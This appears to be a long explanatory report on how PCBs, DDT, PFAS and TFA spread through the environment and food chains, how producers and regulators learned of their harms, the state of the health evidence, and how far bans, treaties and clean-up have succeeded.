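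Surveys of soil with no known source nearby have also found PFOS, at a median of 0.47 micrograms per kilogram worldwide and 0.39 in Swedish forests. In 2018 the Dutch government set a limit of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram for PFOS or PFOA in soil used for building work. The rule halted 70% of Dutch building projects that involved moving soil, and the government relaxed it after builders protested.

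### Gases that turn into acid later

Some PFAS travel as gases and become stable acids only afterwards. The refrigerant HFC-134a, common in car air conditioning, lasts about 14 years in the atmosphere, long enough for winds to spread it around the globe. Hydroxyl radicals gradually break it down, and part of it becomes TFA, the smallest of the perfluoroalkyl acids. TFA dissolves easily in cloud water and falls within days, so it can land on ice caps thousands of kilometres from where the gas was released.

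Hart, Hossaini and colleagues (2026), in *Growth in Production and Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid*, modelled this process for nine refrigerant and industrial gases and four anaesthetics. In their model, the amount of TFA reaching the ground rose from 6,800 tonnes in 2000 to 21,800 tonnes in 2022, and totalled 335,500 tonnes over the period.

The researchers checked the model against ice cores, which preserve past snowfall in layers. It closely matched the records from two Canadian ice caps, and in the model almost all of the rise in TFA there came from replacements for the older gases that damaged the ozone layer. At a third site, on Svalbard, the model gave more TFA than the ice contained, perhaps because summer meltwater had washed some away. Unlike the less volatile PCBs, TFA does not concentrate in cold regions. In the model, it fell most heavily in the tropics and middle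 latitudes and least at the poles.

Carmakers have been replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf, which warms the climate far less. HFO-1234yf breaks down in about 12 days, and nearly all of it becomes TFA. Holland, Adam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *TFA Generation and Deposition over Europe May Currently See a Greater Influence* that the world emitted 22 times as much HFC-134a as HFO-1234yf in 2023, yet HFO-1234yf produced 26–75% as much TFA. (The tonnages in the paper work out at 21–59%.) In parts of Europe, the newer gas deposited up to 3.6 times as much TFA as the older one, even on the assumption most favourable to the newer gas. The global figures are less certain than the European ones because Holland and colleagues scaled up emissions from north-west Europe according to countries' economic output.

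Changing the refrigerant therefore changed where the acid falls. A gas that lasts 14 years spreads its TFA over the whole planet, while one that lasts 12 days deposits much more of its TFA near the countries that use the gas. People can influence how far the TFA spreads by choosing a different refrigerant, but they cannot control where either gas goes once it has escaped.

Scientists still disagree about how serious a problem TFA is. A United Nations panel finds in *Environmental consequences of interacting effects of changes in stratospheric ozone* that current TFA levels in drinking water and surface water are below the thresholds of concern.

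### From water to top predator

Wind and currents dilute a chemical, but its concentration can rise again from each level of a food chain to the next, a process called biomagnification. PCBs biomagnify because animals burn most of the fat they eat for energy but cannot burn the PCBs dissolved in it or easily excrete them.

Suppose seawater contains 10 picograms per litre of a PCB with a K_OW of one million. Plankton take it up directly from the water until their fat holds a million times the concentration in the water, or 10 micrograms per kilogram. A small fish then eats 10 kilograms of plankton fat for every kilogram of fat it builds, and keeps half of the PCB. Its own fat ends up with 10 × 10 × ½ = 50 micrograms per kilogram. If every later step multiplies the concentration by the same factor of five, the chain looks like this:

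| | PCB in fat (micrograms per kilogram) | Multiple of the concentration in water |
|---|---|---|
| Plankton | 10 | 1 million |
| Small fish | 50 | 5 million |
| Cod | 250 | 25 million |
| Seal | 1,250 | 125 million |
| Polar bear | 6,250 | 625 million |

The numbers are illustrative, and real factors differ between animals and between PCBs. Warm-blooded animals usually have higher factors because they burn more food to stay warm. The buildup along the chain also depends on persistence, because an animal that could break the PCB down quickly would pass little of it on.

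Arctic air and water can be fairly clean while Arctic people are heavily exposed, because PCBs become more concentrated at each step up the food chain. Inuit who eat seal and whale are near the top of a long chain. In 1989 Dewailly and colleagues reported high levels of PCBs in the breast milk of Inuit women in Arctic Quebec, far from the places that made or used most PCBs. Mothers pass PCBs to their babies in milk fat, which puts breastfed babies one step higher in the chain.

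Animals can also spread the chemicals that build up in their bodies. At Hop Island in Antarctica, soils in Adélie penguin colonies contained 10 to 100 times as much of these pollutants as soils elsewhere, according to the Australian Antarctic Program. The penguins spend their whole lives in the Antarctic, so they must have picked up the chemicals there and brought them ashore.

PFAS accumulate differently. The perfluoroalkyl acids behave towards organic matter like a substance with a K_OW of only about 100, so fat alone would hardly concentrate them. They bind to proteins, especially albumin in the blood and certain proteins in the liver, so they tend to collect in the blood and liver more than in blubber. Fish can lose some of these acids to the water through their gills, but seals, birds and people cannot, and concentrations often rise more steeply in food chains that end in air-breathing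 animals. *Legacy and Emerging Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances* recounts that by 2001 Giesy and Kannan had found PFOS in wildlife from both industrial and remote regions.

TFA is too small and too soluble to build up in animals like this, but plants can concentrate it. They draw it up with water through their roots, the water evaporates from their leaves, and the TFA stays behind. *PFAS*, a 2026 review of health risk assessment, cites TFA levels of up to 620 micrograms per litre in wine.

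### The deepest trenches

Dead plankton, droppings and carcasses carry PCBs out of the surface waters as they sink. At the bottom, shrimp-like scavengers called amphipods eat almost anything that arrives, from a speck of organic matter to a dead whale, according to Scientific American.

In *Bioaccumulation of persistent organic pollutants in the deepest ocean fauna* (2017), Alan Jamieson and colleagues reported PCBs in amphipods from the Mariana and Kermadec trenches in the Pacific, which are both about 10 kilometres deep and some 7,000 kilometres apart. The most contaminated amphipods, from the Mariana Trench, had about 50 times the PCB levels of crabs from rice fields fed by one of China's most polluted rivers. Crabs and amphipods differ in diet and fat content, so this does not mean the trench itself is 50 times as polluted as the river. Nobody has used PCBs at the bottom of a trench,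 so they must have sunk there.

Newcastle University (2017) described the deep ocean as "highly connected to the surface waters" and a potential sink for pollutants. Katherine Dafforn, an Australian scientist who was not involved in the study, agreed about the connection. She added that researchers had not yet tested whether the pollutants harm trench animals or build up further along their food chain (ZME Science, 2017).

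## How harms became known only after the chemicals had spread

Industry had been making PCBs for 37 years when a Swedish chemist identified them in wildlife in 1966. That discovery later allowed researchers to look for PCBs in Pacific trenches. The delay between manufacture and discovery was shorter for DDT and much longer for PFAS.

| | Production begins | Early public warnings | Wide spread or serious harm becomes public | Gap |
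|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs | 1929 | 1930s: sick workers | 1966: wildlife; 1968: mass poisoning | 37–39 years |
| DDT | Early 1940s | 1946: dead fish and birds | 1962: *Silent Spring*; 1967: thin eggshells | About 20–25 years |
| PFAS | Late 1940s | 1968: fluorine in human blood | 2001: wildlife worldwide; 2011–2012: links to disease | About 50–65 years |

### Sick workers, Swedish pike and Japanese rice oil

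Factory workers showed the first signs of harm from PCBs. Many people who handled PCBs or chlorinated naphthalenes, a related group of insulating materials, developed chloracne, a severe and lasting form of acne. Doctors had known about chloracne for years when Drinker, Warren and Bennett investigated whether such chemicals also damaged internal organs. Their 1937 paper, *The Problem of Possible Systemic Effects from Certain Chlorinated Hydrocarbons*, reported liver damage in rats that had breathed the vapours. In 1939 another team blamed PCBs and chlorinated naphthalenes for the deaths of three workers, according to *Polychlorobiphenyls (PCB's) and their Interference with Pesticide Residue Analysis*.

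These reports could not show how dangerous PCBs were on their own, because workers often handled both kinds of chemical. They described heavy exposure in factories and gave little reason to expect PCBs in fish or eagles.

Søren Jensen, a chemist in Stockholm, was measuring DDT in Swedish wildlife in 1964 when he detected a series of chlorinated compounds he could not identify. He also found them in museum specimens from before farmers used DDT, so they could not be DDT residues. Jensen took about two years to identify them as PCBs. New Scientist's *Report of a New Chemical Hazard* (1966) records that he had found them in some 200 pike from different parts of Sweden, in a dead eagle, and in the hair of Jensen, his wife and their five-month-old daughter. He did not yet know the source, but suspected smoke from industry and rubbish dumps.

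Two years later, more than 1,800 people fell ill after eating rice oil contaminated with PCBs. The PCBs, used as a heating fluid at a factory in western Japan, had leaked from a pipe into the oil. The illness, which became known as Yusho, or oil disease, caused chloracne, fatigue and numb limbs. Hundreds of thousands of chickens had died earlier that year from feed made with a by-product of the same oil.

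A similar accident followed in Taiwan in 1979. *New Thinking on Neurodevelopment* describes how children of women who had eaten the Taiwanese oil developed more slowly and scored lower on cognitive tests. But heat had turned some of the PCBs in both oils into chlorinated dibenzofurans, which are far more toxic, and researchers now attribute much of the illness to them. The poisonings are therefore weak evidence about the effects of the small amounts of PCBs in an ordinary diet.

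### What Monsanto knew

Monsanto's defence is that it did not know until the late 1960s that PCBs harmed people or persisted in the environment, and that it then acted quickly and openly. This summary comes from *Anniston, Alabama* by EWG, a campaign group that rejects the defence.

The claim about persistence is plausible for the years before 1966, since chemists outside Monsanto had not noticed PCBs in wildlife either. But the company did know how stable its PCBs were, because customers bought them for their stability.

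The claim that harm became known only after the chemicals had spread is much weaker for harm to people. Medical journals had published reports of harm to workers since the 1930s, and in 1955 Monsanto's medical director, Emmet Kelly, wrote to a colleague that the company knew its PCB mixtures were toxic but had not defined a precise limit. Monsanto could fairly say only that it knew of no harm at low doses, and it had not looked for any. It commissioned long-term animal studies only after PCBs had been found in wildlife. The contractor was Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, and in 1983 a US jury convicted former managers there of falsifying safety tests on other products.

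By 1970 Monsanto was following the wildlife research closely. Keller (1970), in an internal report on the company's PCB programme, noted that British researchers had found more PCBs in birds that ate fish than in birds that ate mammals. SourceWatch's *Monsanto's Global Pollution Legacy*, a page on a campaigning wiki, quotes the two formal objectives of a committee the company set up in 1969: to permit continued sales and profits, and to protect its image. It adds that in 1970 Monsanto arranged for reports on PCBs in its waste water to stay confidential unless the company released them. These second-hand quotations come from a hostile source. If they are accurate, Monsanto was less candid than it says, although it did stop selling PCBs for most open uses in the early 1970s.

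### DDT and thin eggshells

Paul Müller won the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1948 for discovering that DDT kills insects. Armies had dusted soldiers and civilians with it to stop typhus, with few immediate ill effects. Biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service had warned in 1946 that spraying could kill fish and birds, but their warning reached few people outside the field.

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist who had worked for the same agency, brought the evidence together in *Silent Spring* in 1962. In one of her examples, towns sprayed elms to protect them from disease, earthworms ate the fallen leaves, and American robins died after eating the worms. She also reported that bald eagles were raising hardly any young. She suspected insecticides but could not explain how they would cause this.

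The explanation came from old egg collections. Derek Ratcliffe, a British biologist, had noticed in the 1950s that peregrine falcons often had broken eggs in their nests. He weighed shells collected over many decades and divided each weight by the size of the egg. In 1967 he reported that peregrine shells had suddenly become about a fifth lighter around 1947, soon after DDT came into general use. A year later, Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported that shells in American collections had changed at the same time, becoming at least 19% thinner in three declining species of birds of prey. They also measured herring gull eggs from five states and found thinner shells where there was more DDE.

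The date helped rule out other possible causes. PCBs had been on the market since 1929, and dieldrin, another insecticide, came into wide use only in the 1950s. According to Keller, British researchers were telling Monsanto off the record in 1970 that pesticides, not PCBs, had caused the thinning.

In later feeding experiments, DDE thinned the eggshells of mallards by about 13% and those of captive American kestrels by about 10%. It hardly affected chickens, the most convenient laboratory bird, so tests on them would have missed the problem.

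Together, the timing, the residues and the experiments are very strong evidence that DDE thins eggshells. How much of each population decline the thinning caused is less certain. In Britain, dieldrin also killed adult peregrines outright, and biologists still disagree about which effect mattered more.

### What 3M and DuPont found

In 1968 the American researcher Donald Taves reported in *Nature* that human blood contained fluorine bound in organic compounds. Few scientists followed this up. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) recounts that when 3M tested its own workers, some had up to 1,000 times the background level of organic fluorine in their blood.

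The producers already had signs that PFAS were toxic. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) reviews 39 documents from DuPont and 3M, dated 1961 to 2006. In the earliest, DuPont's head of toxicology reported that chemicals used to make Teflon enlarged the livers of rats at low doses. A 1970 memo described PFOA as "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1978 researchers working for 3M gave PFOA to monkeys for 90 days. Every monkey on the highest dose died, as did three of the four on the next highest, and the researchers found damage to bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes.

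In 1981 DuPont learned that two of eight babies recently born to women who worked with PFOA had eye defects. A rat study had just found abnormal eyes in fetuses. The company moved women away from PFOA, but told employees that it knew of no evidence of birth defects caused by PFOA at DuPont. A year later, after a second, less worrying rat study, it let women of childbearing age return.

Eight births are too few to prove anything. But about 3% of babies have a major birth defect of some kind, and at that rate the chance that two or more of eight babies would have one is about 2%. Eye defects alone are much rarer, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

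DuPont found PFOA in local drinking water in 1984, and a nearby water district told its customers about the contamination in 2000. 3M had preliminary evidence in 1993 that goats pass PFOS into their milk. It noted in a document that women would probably do the same, but it did not publish the goat finding.

Some of what the industry knew about PFAS was public by 1980. That year, 3M's medical director published the raised levels in workers' blood, and a review summarised some of the monkey results. By the late 1980s, published animal research had indicated that PFOA might be a severe health risk. Gaber and colleagues therefore overstate the secrecy when they conclude that the industry knew PFAS were toxic 40 years before the public health community did. Their argument is stronger for birth defects. They say the companies knew of a link to PFAS more than 30 years before it appeared in the medical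 literature. Their documents came from Robert Bilott, the lawyer who first sued DuPont over PFAS, so they are probably not representative of company records.

### The C8 Science Panel

Bilott's first case, in 1998, was for a farmer whose land lay next to a DuPont dump in West Virginia. The documents he obtained led to a class action by people whose drinking water contained PFOA, also called C8 because it has eight carbon atoms. Under the settlement, which a court approved in 2005, DuPont and the residents jointly chose a panel of epidemiologists to find out whether PFOA had made people ill.

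The panel had an unusually large population to study, with 69,030 people enrolled in a survey in 2005 and 2006. For the long-term study, researchers interviewed residents and plant workers between 2008 and 2011, then checked reported diseases against medical records and registries (Winquist, Lally and colleagues, *Design, Methods, and Population for a Study of PFOA Health Effects*, 2013).

For each disease, the panel had to decide whether a connection with PFOA was more likely than not among the people in the settlement. In 2011 and 2012 it found a "probable link" for six conditions: high cholesterol, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, testicular cancer, kidney cancer and high blood pressure in pregnancy. *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension “Probably Linked” to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that the first finding required DuPont to pay up to $235 million for medical monitoring.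 More than 3,500 injury claims later settled for $670.7 million.

"More likely than not" is a lower standard than scientists usually require to call something a cause, and some of the evidence was limited. In *Perfluorooctanoic Acid Exposure and Cancer Outcomes in a Contaminated Community*, residents with high estimated exposure had twice the usual odds of kidney cancer, but the two most exposed groups together included only 31 cases. The panel also acknowledged that highly exposed workers had more kidney cancer than their colleagues but not more than the US population.

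### Why it took so long to see the harm

Chemists first needed instruments that could detect the chemicals. In 1957 James Lovelock invented the electron capture detector, which could measure tiny amounts of chlorinated compounds. Without it, Jensen could hardly have found PCBs in pike. Organic fluorine was harder to measure, and Grandjean notes that chemists could not do so reliably at environmental levels until the late 1970s. Until at least 1990, researchers outside the industry also could not buy the radioactively labelled PFOA they needed to trace the chemical through the body.

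Scientists could find a chemical in the environment without knowing what harm it would do. Cousins and colleagues give the example of chlorofluorocarbons, persistent refrigerant gases that Lovelock found in the atmosphere. In 1973 he concluded that they posed "no conceivable hazard", because nobody yet knew that they could destroy ozone.

Many effects also appear long after exposure. *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* (2018) describes a European assessment that relied on a study of semen quality in young men. The researchers had measured dioxins, chlorinated relatives of PCBs, in blood taken from the same people at age nine, about a decade before the effect could be seen.

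Standard tests could miss effects on the young. In a 2003 experiment, rats given high doses of PFOS throughout pregnancy gave birth to live pups, but more than 95% died within a day, an effect that a test on adult rats alone would have missed. Effects on the immune system are a less clear example of late discovery, because the 1978 monkey study had already shown damage to immune organs. In 1992 Frank Gilliland, who studied 3M's workers for his thesis, wrote that nobody had reported any follow-up.

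As researchers looked for more kinds of effect, regulators lowered the amounts they considered safe:

| | Earlier limits | Latest limit |
|---|---|---|
| PFOA in US drinking water (parts per trillion) | 400 (2009); 70, combined with PFOS (2016); 0.004 (2022) | 4 (2024, legally binding) |
| Dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs in EU food (picograms per kilogram of body weight a week) | 14 (until 2018); 2 (2018) | 0.6 (2026) |
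| TFA in the EU (milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day) | 0.05 | 0.014 (2026) |

Not all of these reductions reflect newly discovered harm. In 2016 the EPA knew about PFOS's effects on immunity but declined to base its advisory on them. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* explains that New Jersey's regulators based their PFOS limit on the same kind of effect. The EPA's 2022 advisories relied on immune effects in children. The binding limit is higher because it also has to be practical for water companies to meet.

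The 2026 limit for dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs uses new international weights for each compound's toxicity. The new weights also change the calculated exposure, so part of the limit's drop from 2 to 0.6 comes from the change in scale.

### Ignorance, secrecy and inaction

Much of the delay over DDT happened because people did not know about the harm. Nobody reported eggshell thinning until 1967, 20 years after it began, and the feeding experiments came later still. Nobody acted on PCBs in wildlife before 1966 for the same reason. Monsanto is partly responsible for how little people knew about the long-term effects of PCBs, because it sold them for nearly three decades without testing for such effects.

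The evidence that producers held back knowledge is strongest for PFAS. DuPont and 3M had results on birth defects, drinking water and milk that outside scientists could have checked. 3M did not give the EPA a report on PFAS in blood-bank samples until 1998. According to an internal 3M document cited by Grandjean, the purpose of publishing was to show that there was no medical basis for blaming health effects on the company's products. Grandjean has worked as an expert for Minnesota in a lawsuit against 3M, so he is not neutral, but others can check the documents independently.

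The companies' main defence was that their evidence did not show harm to people. In 2006 DuPont asked the EPA to state that PFOA had no known effects on human health. The evidence was inconclusive for several diseases, and for some it still is. But US law required companies to report information about substantial risks without waiting for proof. The EPA took action against DuPont in 2004 for failing to report what it knew about PFOA. DuPont settled for $10.25 million plus $6.2 million for environmental projects, without admitting liability. The total was less than 2% of the roughly $1 billion a year DuPont earned from products that depended on PFOA.

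Governments also failed to act on what was already public. Reports on sick PCB workers appeared three decades before any major restriction. Neither Taves's discovery of fluorine in blood nor 3M's 1980 paper led to an official investigation of PFAS. The United States did not ban most uses of DDT until about a decade after *Silent Spring*.

If DuPont and 3M had published all their results by the early 1980s, regulators could have restricted PFOA and PFOS up to 20 years earlier, which would have prevented a great deal of pollution. But companies had already been making PFAS for more than 30 years by then, so disclosure would have shortened the delay without removing it. The same is true of PCBs, because Monsanto could not have disclosed that they were spreading through wildlife before somebody had measured it.

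### Where the health evidence stands

Researchers agree about some effects of PFAS and still dispute others. Grandjean compares the C8 panel's findings with a 2022 review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine and with his own assessment:

| Effect | C8 panel (PFOA only) | National Academies, 2022 | Grandjean, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker antibody response | No link listed | Sufficient evidence | Sufficient |
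| High cholesterol | Probable link | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Reduced fetal and infant growth | No link listed | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Kidney cancer | Probable link | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | Probable link | Suggestive | Sufficient |
| Changes in liver enzymes | No link listed | Suggestive | Sufficient |
| Thyroid disease | Probable link | Suggestive | Suggestive |
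| Ulcerative colitis | Probable link | Suggestive | Possible |

The evidence of harm is among the strongest for antibodies. In a study of 587 children, those with twice as much PFOS and PFOA in their blood had roughly half as many antibodies after vaccination. How often this makes children ill is less clear. Some studies link PFAS to more hospital stays for infections in young children, but one found no link in older children.

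The evidence on thyroid disease has weakened. Former members of the C8 panel acknowledged this in 2020, after larger studies had found no consistent effect.

Kidney cancer is the most disputed of the harms linked to PFOA. Boston, Keck and colleagues, who work for the environmental consultancy Roux, argue in *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* (2025) that recent studies support "no causal relationship" between PFOA and the disease. One study of 324 patients found that the odds of kidney cancer rose by 68% with each doubling of PFOA in the blood (95% confidence interval 7% to 163%). Some of the same researchers repeated the work in a more diverse population with 428 patients and found no increase. A pooled analysis of earlier studies estimated a 23% higher risk, with an interval from 1% lower to 51% higher.

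That pooled result falls just short of statistical significance, but it fits a moderate increase in risk better than no increase. Boston and colleagues also call the kidney evidence "inconclusive and equivocal", which matches these numbers better than their conclusion does. They leave out animal and laboratory evidence, which the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) largely relied on when it classed PFOA as a human carcinogen in 2023. IARC judged the human evidence on kidney cancer to be limited.

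The poisonings showed that oil contaminated with PCBs can cause serious illness, and studies of ordinary exposure have linked PCBs to slower development in children. In June 2026 EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, found that people of all ages in Europe take in more dioxins and dioxin-like PCBs than its new limit allows, with toddlers and children furthest above it. The limit is meant to protect male reproductive development. The evidence against PCBs themselves is less direct, because the human study behind the 2018 limit found an association for dioxins and furans, but not for dioxins, furans and dioxin-like PCBs combined.

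DDT's effect on birds is much better established than its effects on people. IARC classed DDT as probably carcinogenic in 2015, based on limited evidence in humans.

The evidence on TFA is still changing. EFSA cut the acceptable daily intake by a factor of about 3.5 in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *EU watchdog reduces safe level of exposure to ‘forever chemical’ TFA* (2026). The main concern is TFA's effect on the thyroid hormone thyroxine, and researchers still need to study whether it affects cancer or immunity. Scientists know even less about most other PFAS. Nearly all the human studies concern a handful of compounds, while the European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) counts more than 1,400 that companies make and use.

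## What bans, treaties and clean-up could and could not bring back

Once governments accepted that PCBs, DDT and some PFAS were doing harm, they had to stop new production, retrieve the stock in use, and remove what had already dispersed. Nearly every country has stopped producing PCBs, and some, mostly rich ones, have retrieved the PCBs that were in use. Nobody has removed the dispersed chemicals except in a few heavily polluted places, where the results are mixed.

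### Stopping production

By 1972, six years after Jensen identified PCBs in pike, Sweden had a law against making, importing or using them, as *Revisiting old lessons from classic literature on persistent global pollutants* recounts. The OECD countries restricted open uses the following year, Canada banned new uses in 1977, and the United States banned manufacture in 1979. Czechoslovakia's factory ran until 1984, and North Korea was still making PCBs when Melymuk and colleagues did their global survey in 2022.

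A national ban could still allow exports. The US ban on DDT covered only domestic use, so the Montrose Chemical Corporation kept making it in Los Angeles for export until 1982.

3M stopped making PFOS before any government had banned it. The company announced the phase-out in May 2000, under pressure from the EPA, and completed it in 2002. Chinese manufacturers then expanded production of PFOS chemicals, so the world's output fell by less than 3M's did. In 2006 eight companies agreed with the EPA to eliminate PFOA from their emissions and products by 2015. In 2022 3M announced that it would stop making all PFAS by the end of 2025.

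The Stockholm Convention was meant to close the gaps between countries. It began with 12 chemicals or groups of chemicals, including PCBs and DDT. Member governments can add another after a committee of experts has checked that it qualifies as a persistent organic pollutant. They put it in Annex A if they want to end its production and use, or in Annex B if they only want to restrict them. (Annex C covers by-products such as dioxins.)

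Annexes A and B both allow exceptions. A "specific exemption" normally lapses after five years unless governments extend it. An "acceptable purpose" in Annex B has no fixed end date, so countries can still use DDT against malaria mosquitoes. The 2009 listing of PFOS similarly allowed farmers to keep using Sulfluramid against leaf-cutting ants, and this pesticide is the suspected source of PFOS in seawater near the Rio de la Plata.

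Even with exceptions, listing a chemical that industry still needs is difficult. At a 2025 meeting, governments added the insecticide chlorpyrifos, medium-chain chlorinated paraffins and the longer-chain relatives of PFOA to the treaty. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) notes that complex supply chains and the chemicals' economic importance made these decisions harder. The treaty also has no mechanism for dealing with members that break its rules, and the United States has never ratified it.

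PCB emissions fell by more than 60% between 2001 and 2020, according to *Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances*, which appears to use European Union data. Not all of that decline was due to the treaty, because European countries had stopped making PCBs well before 2001 and emissions would have fallen anyway as old equipment wore out.

### Replacement by similar compounds

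When a chemical leaves the market, its users still need something that does the same job. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins replaced PCBs in many open uses, such as paints and sealants. They turned out to be persistent pollutants too, and the Stockholm Convention has restricted them since 2018. Manufacturers had by then switched to medium-chain chlorinated paraffins, which governments added to the convention in 2025. Regulators took years to assess each substitute, and it kept escaping into the environment in the meantime.

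The same happened with PFAS. DuPont replaced PFOA in making Teflon with HFPO-DA, better known as GenX. It leaves the body faster than PFOA, but it is also very persistent and soluble in water. By 2017 researchers had reported it in the Cape Fear River in North Carolina, downstream of a factory, and in drinking water taken from the river. In 2024 the EPA set a limit for it in drinking water.

Many farmers replaced DDT with organophosphate insecticides, which generally break down much faster. Several of these are far more poisonous to the people who spray them, so farm workers took on a new risk, though most of it ends when the spraying stops.

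Chlorinated paraffins and GenX were poor substitutes largely because their makers wanted them to be as stable as the chemicals they replaced. The European Union is considering restricting PFAS as a family, so that manufacturers could not avoid the restriction by switching from one PFAS to another.

The proposal has moved slowly. The five national authorities registered their intention in July 2021. The risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) finished its work in March 2026, and the agency's economic committee adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. Both committees want a broad restriction, but Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* says the risk committee favours a full ban, while the economic committee prefers a ban with exemptions for particular uses. Slides from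 ECHA (2026) list eight sectors that neither committee evaluated in detail, including seals, machinery and military equipment.

No general EU restriction on PFAS is in force yet. The European Commission must still draft the law, which then goes to member states for consideration and to the European Parliament and the Council for scrutiny, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for the new legislation. Jornal de Brasília's *Comitê da UE defende restrições aos chamados “químicos eternos”* (2026) gives 2027 as the date for the proposal only, which is more consistent with the steps that remain.

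A ban also needs inspectors to enforce it. The European Court of Auditors found that a third of member states carry out no checks to enforce existing PFAS restrictions under chemicals law.

### Retrieving PCBs from equipment and stores

For PCBs, the Stockholm Convention requires more than withdrawal. Members must stop using equipment with more than 50 milligrams of PCBs per kilogram by 2025 and bring all such material under "environmentally sound management" by 2028, which usually means burning it at high temperature. Specially built landfills or underground mines are acceptable for large volumes of weakly contaminated waste.

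By 2016, countries had dealt with only 17% of the contaminated material, at about 200,000 tonnes a year. Meeting the 2028 deadline would have taken about 1 million tonnes a year from then on. In 2022 Melymuk and colleagues put the remainder at more than 10 million tonnes and concluded that at most 30% of countries were on track. They sorted the 174 treaty members that had submitted reports, and these were the main groups:

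| Progress with PCBs | Countries |
|---|---|
| Only a partial or preliminary inventory | 72 |
| Complete inventory, but no capacity to dispose of PCBs safely | 23 |
| Inventory and capacity, but no significant progress | 11 |
| Removing and destroying PCBs | 34 |
| Sound management achieved | 23 |

Many of the partial inventories cover only transformers, or only the public electricity company's transformers. Transformers account for about 48% of the PCBs ever produced, so these inventories may miss half of the total.

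Some owners got rid of the evidence of PCB contamination. In Malawi, people emptied suspect equipment onto the ground before inspectors could test it. Owners of transformer shops in the Dominican Republic repeatedly replaced some of the oil with clean oil, which brought the PCB concentration below the legal threshold, and sold the PCB oil to illegal foundries. In Ghana, PCB oil went into beauty creams. An owner who declares a contaminated transformer may have to pay for its disposal, whereas a car owner who answers a recall letter gets a free repair.

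Canada and Czechia did much better. Melymuk and colleagues compared them with the United States by estimating the mass of pure PCBs, leaving out the oil or soil that contained them:

| | Earlier stock | Later stock |
|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 424 tonnes (2006) | 0.8 tonnes (2016) |
| Czechia | 460 tonnes (2005) | 2.8 tonnes (2016) |
| Registered US transformers | 770 tonnes (2006) | 776 tonnes (2020) |

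The first two falls are both about 99%. Toronto is only one city, but Canada claims a similar reduction nationwide in its report to the treaty. The Czech figure is less certain, because officials often did not know the concentration of PCBs in a given machine. As much as 17% of the stock could have remained. Neither inventory properly covers open uses such as paint and sealant.

For the United States, the paper reports a 3% reduction, although its own tonnages show a slight rise. Neither figure is reliable. Owners need not tell the EPA when they scrap a registered transformer, so some listed transformers may be gone. Others were never registered. The register listed about 20,000 transformers from 1998 to 2018, but disposal records for the same years show more than 180,000. The country has taken about 100,000 tonnes of PCBs out of use, but nobody knows how much is left.

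Canada's 2008 regulations set deadlines for owners to stop using PCBs, with special attention to equipment near schools and hospitals. Inspectors visited sites to check, and in 2015 they found 89% compliance among 44 companies that were due to remove and destroy equipment. Czechia had to meet a 2010 European deadline for large, highly contaminated equipment. The United States has no deadline for removing PCBs and relies on owners to report themselves. It has at least as much money and technical skill as the other two countries, so the rules probably explain much of the difference in progress. Miriam Diamond, one of the paper's authors, credits Canada's success to effective regulation and good governance in *Long-banned toxic chemicals remain a global threat* (2022).

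Canada and Czechia also dealt with the most concentrated material first. A group of internationally funded projects spent an average of about $5,000 per tonne of PCB waste, including training and education. A tonne of the original transformer fluid contains roughly 600 kilograms of PCBs, so at that price each kilogram costs about $8 to remove. A tonne of lightly contaminated mineral oil may contain only 250 grams, which raises the cost to $20,000 per kilogram. Because Czechia started with the most concentrated material, the PCBs in its inventory fell by 99% between 2005 and 2016, even though the recorded mass of contaminated material doubled as officials counted smaller items.

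Money is a bigger obstacle elsewhere. *Reviewing the relevance of dioxin and PCB sources for food* estimates that treating the 14 million tonnes then remaining would cost between $14 billion and $70 billion. The Global Environment Facility, the main international fund for this work, had less than $1 billion for all persistent organic pollutants in its funding round at the time. Producers have paid only through legal settlements. Of the 23 countries that have achieved sound management, all but Nepal, Kenya and Micronesia are rich or highly developed.

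The 2025 deadline has passed. UNDP, the United Nations agency that runs many of these projects, reported in April of that year in *Eliminating polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs)* that most countries had been unable to meet it. Contaminated transformers were still running, and many countries lacked disposal plants and trained staff to run them. Results varied widely even with outside help. A project in Argentina disposed of 4,591 tonnes against a plan of 2,000, while one in Ghana disposed of about 51 tonnes out of 160.

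In the same month, the UN Environment Programme again said that only 30% of countries were on track to meet the 2025 and 2028 deadlines (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). That is the same share as in 2022, so either progress had stalled or the agency was repeating an old estimate. A new progress report for the next conference of treaty members was still being prepared in December 2025 (Stockholm Convention, *PCB webinar*, 2025).

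Melymuk and colleagues argue that PCBs were one of the simpler cases, because most went into large, closed machines owned by big companies. Some PFAS is in similar places, and several US states have collected old firefighting foam from fire stations. But millions of people own carpets, jackets and pans that may contain PFAS, and few know which ones do.

### Digging up what has dispersed

Clean-up crews can collect a dispersed chemical only where it is still fairly concentrated, as in the upper Hudson River in New York State. Two General Electric factories discharged as much as 590 tonnes of PCBs into the river between 1947 and 1977. From 2009 to 2015 the company dredged about 2.1 million cubic metres of mud from the riverbed and shipped it to landfills.

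The dredged mud contained about 140 tonnes of PCBs. General Electric put the cost of the dredging at about $1.7 billion, or roughly $12,000 per kilogram of PCBs. That is about 1,500 times the cost of removing a kilogram from undiluted transformer fluid, but less than the cost of removing one from lightly contaminated oil. The dredging removed only part of what the factories had discharged. The rest had moved downstream, evaporated or stayed in the riverbed. In 2024 the EPA said it needed more years of data to tell whether the fish were recovering as planned.

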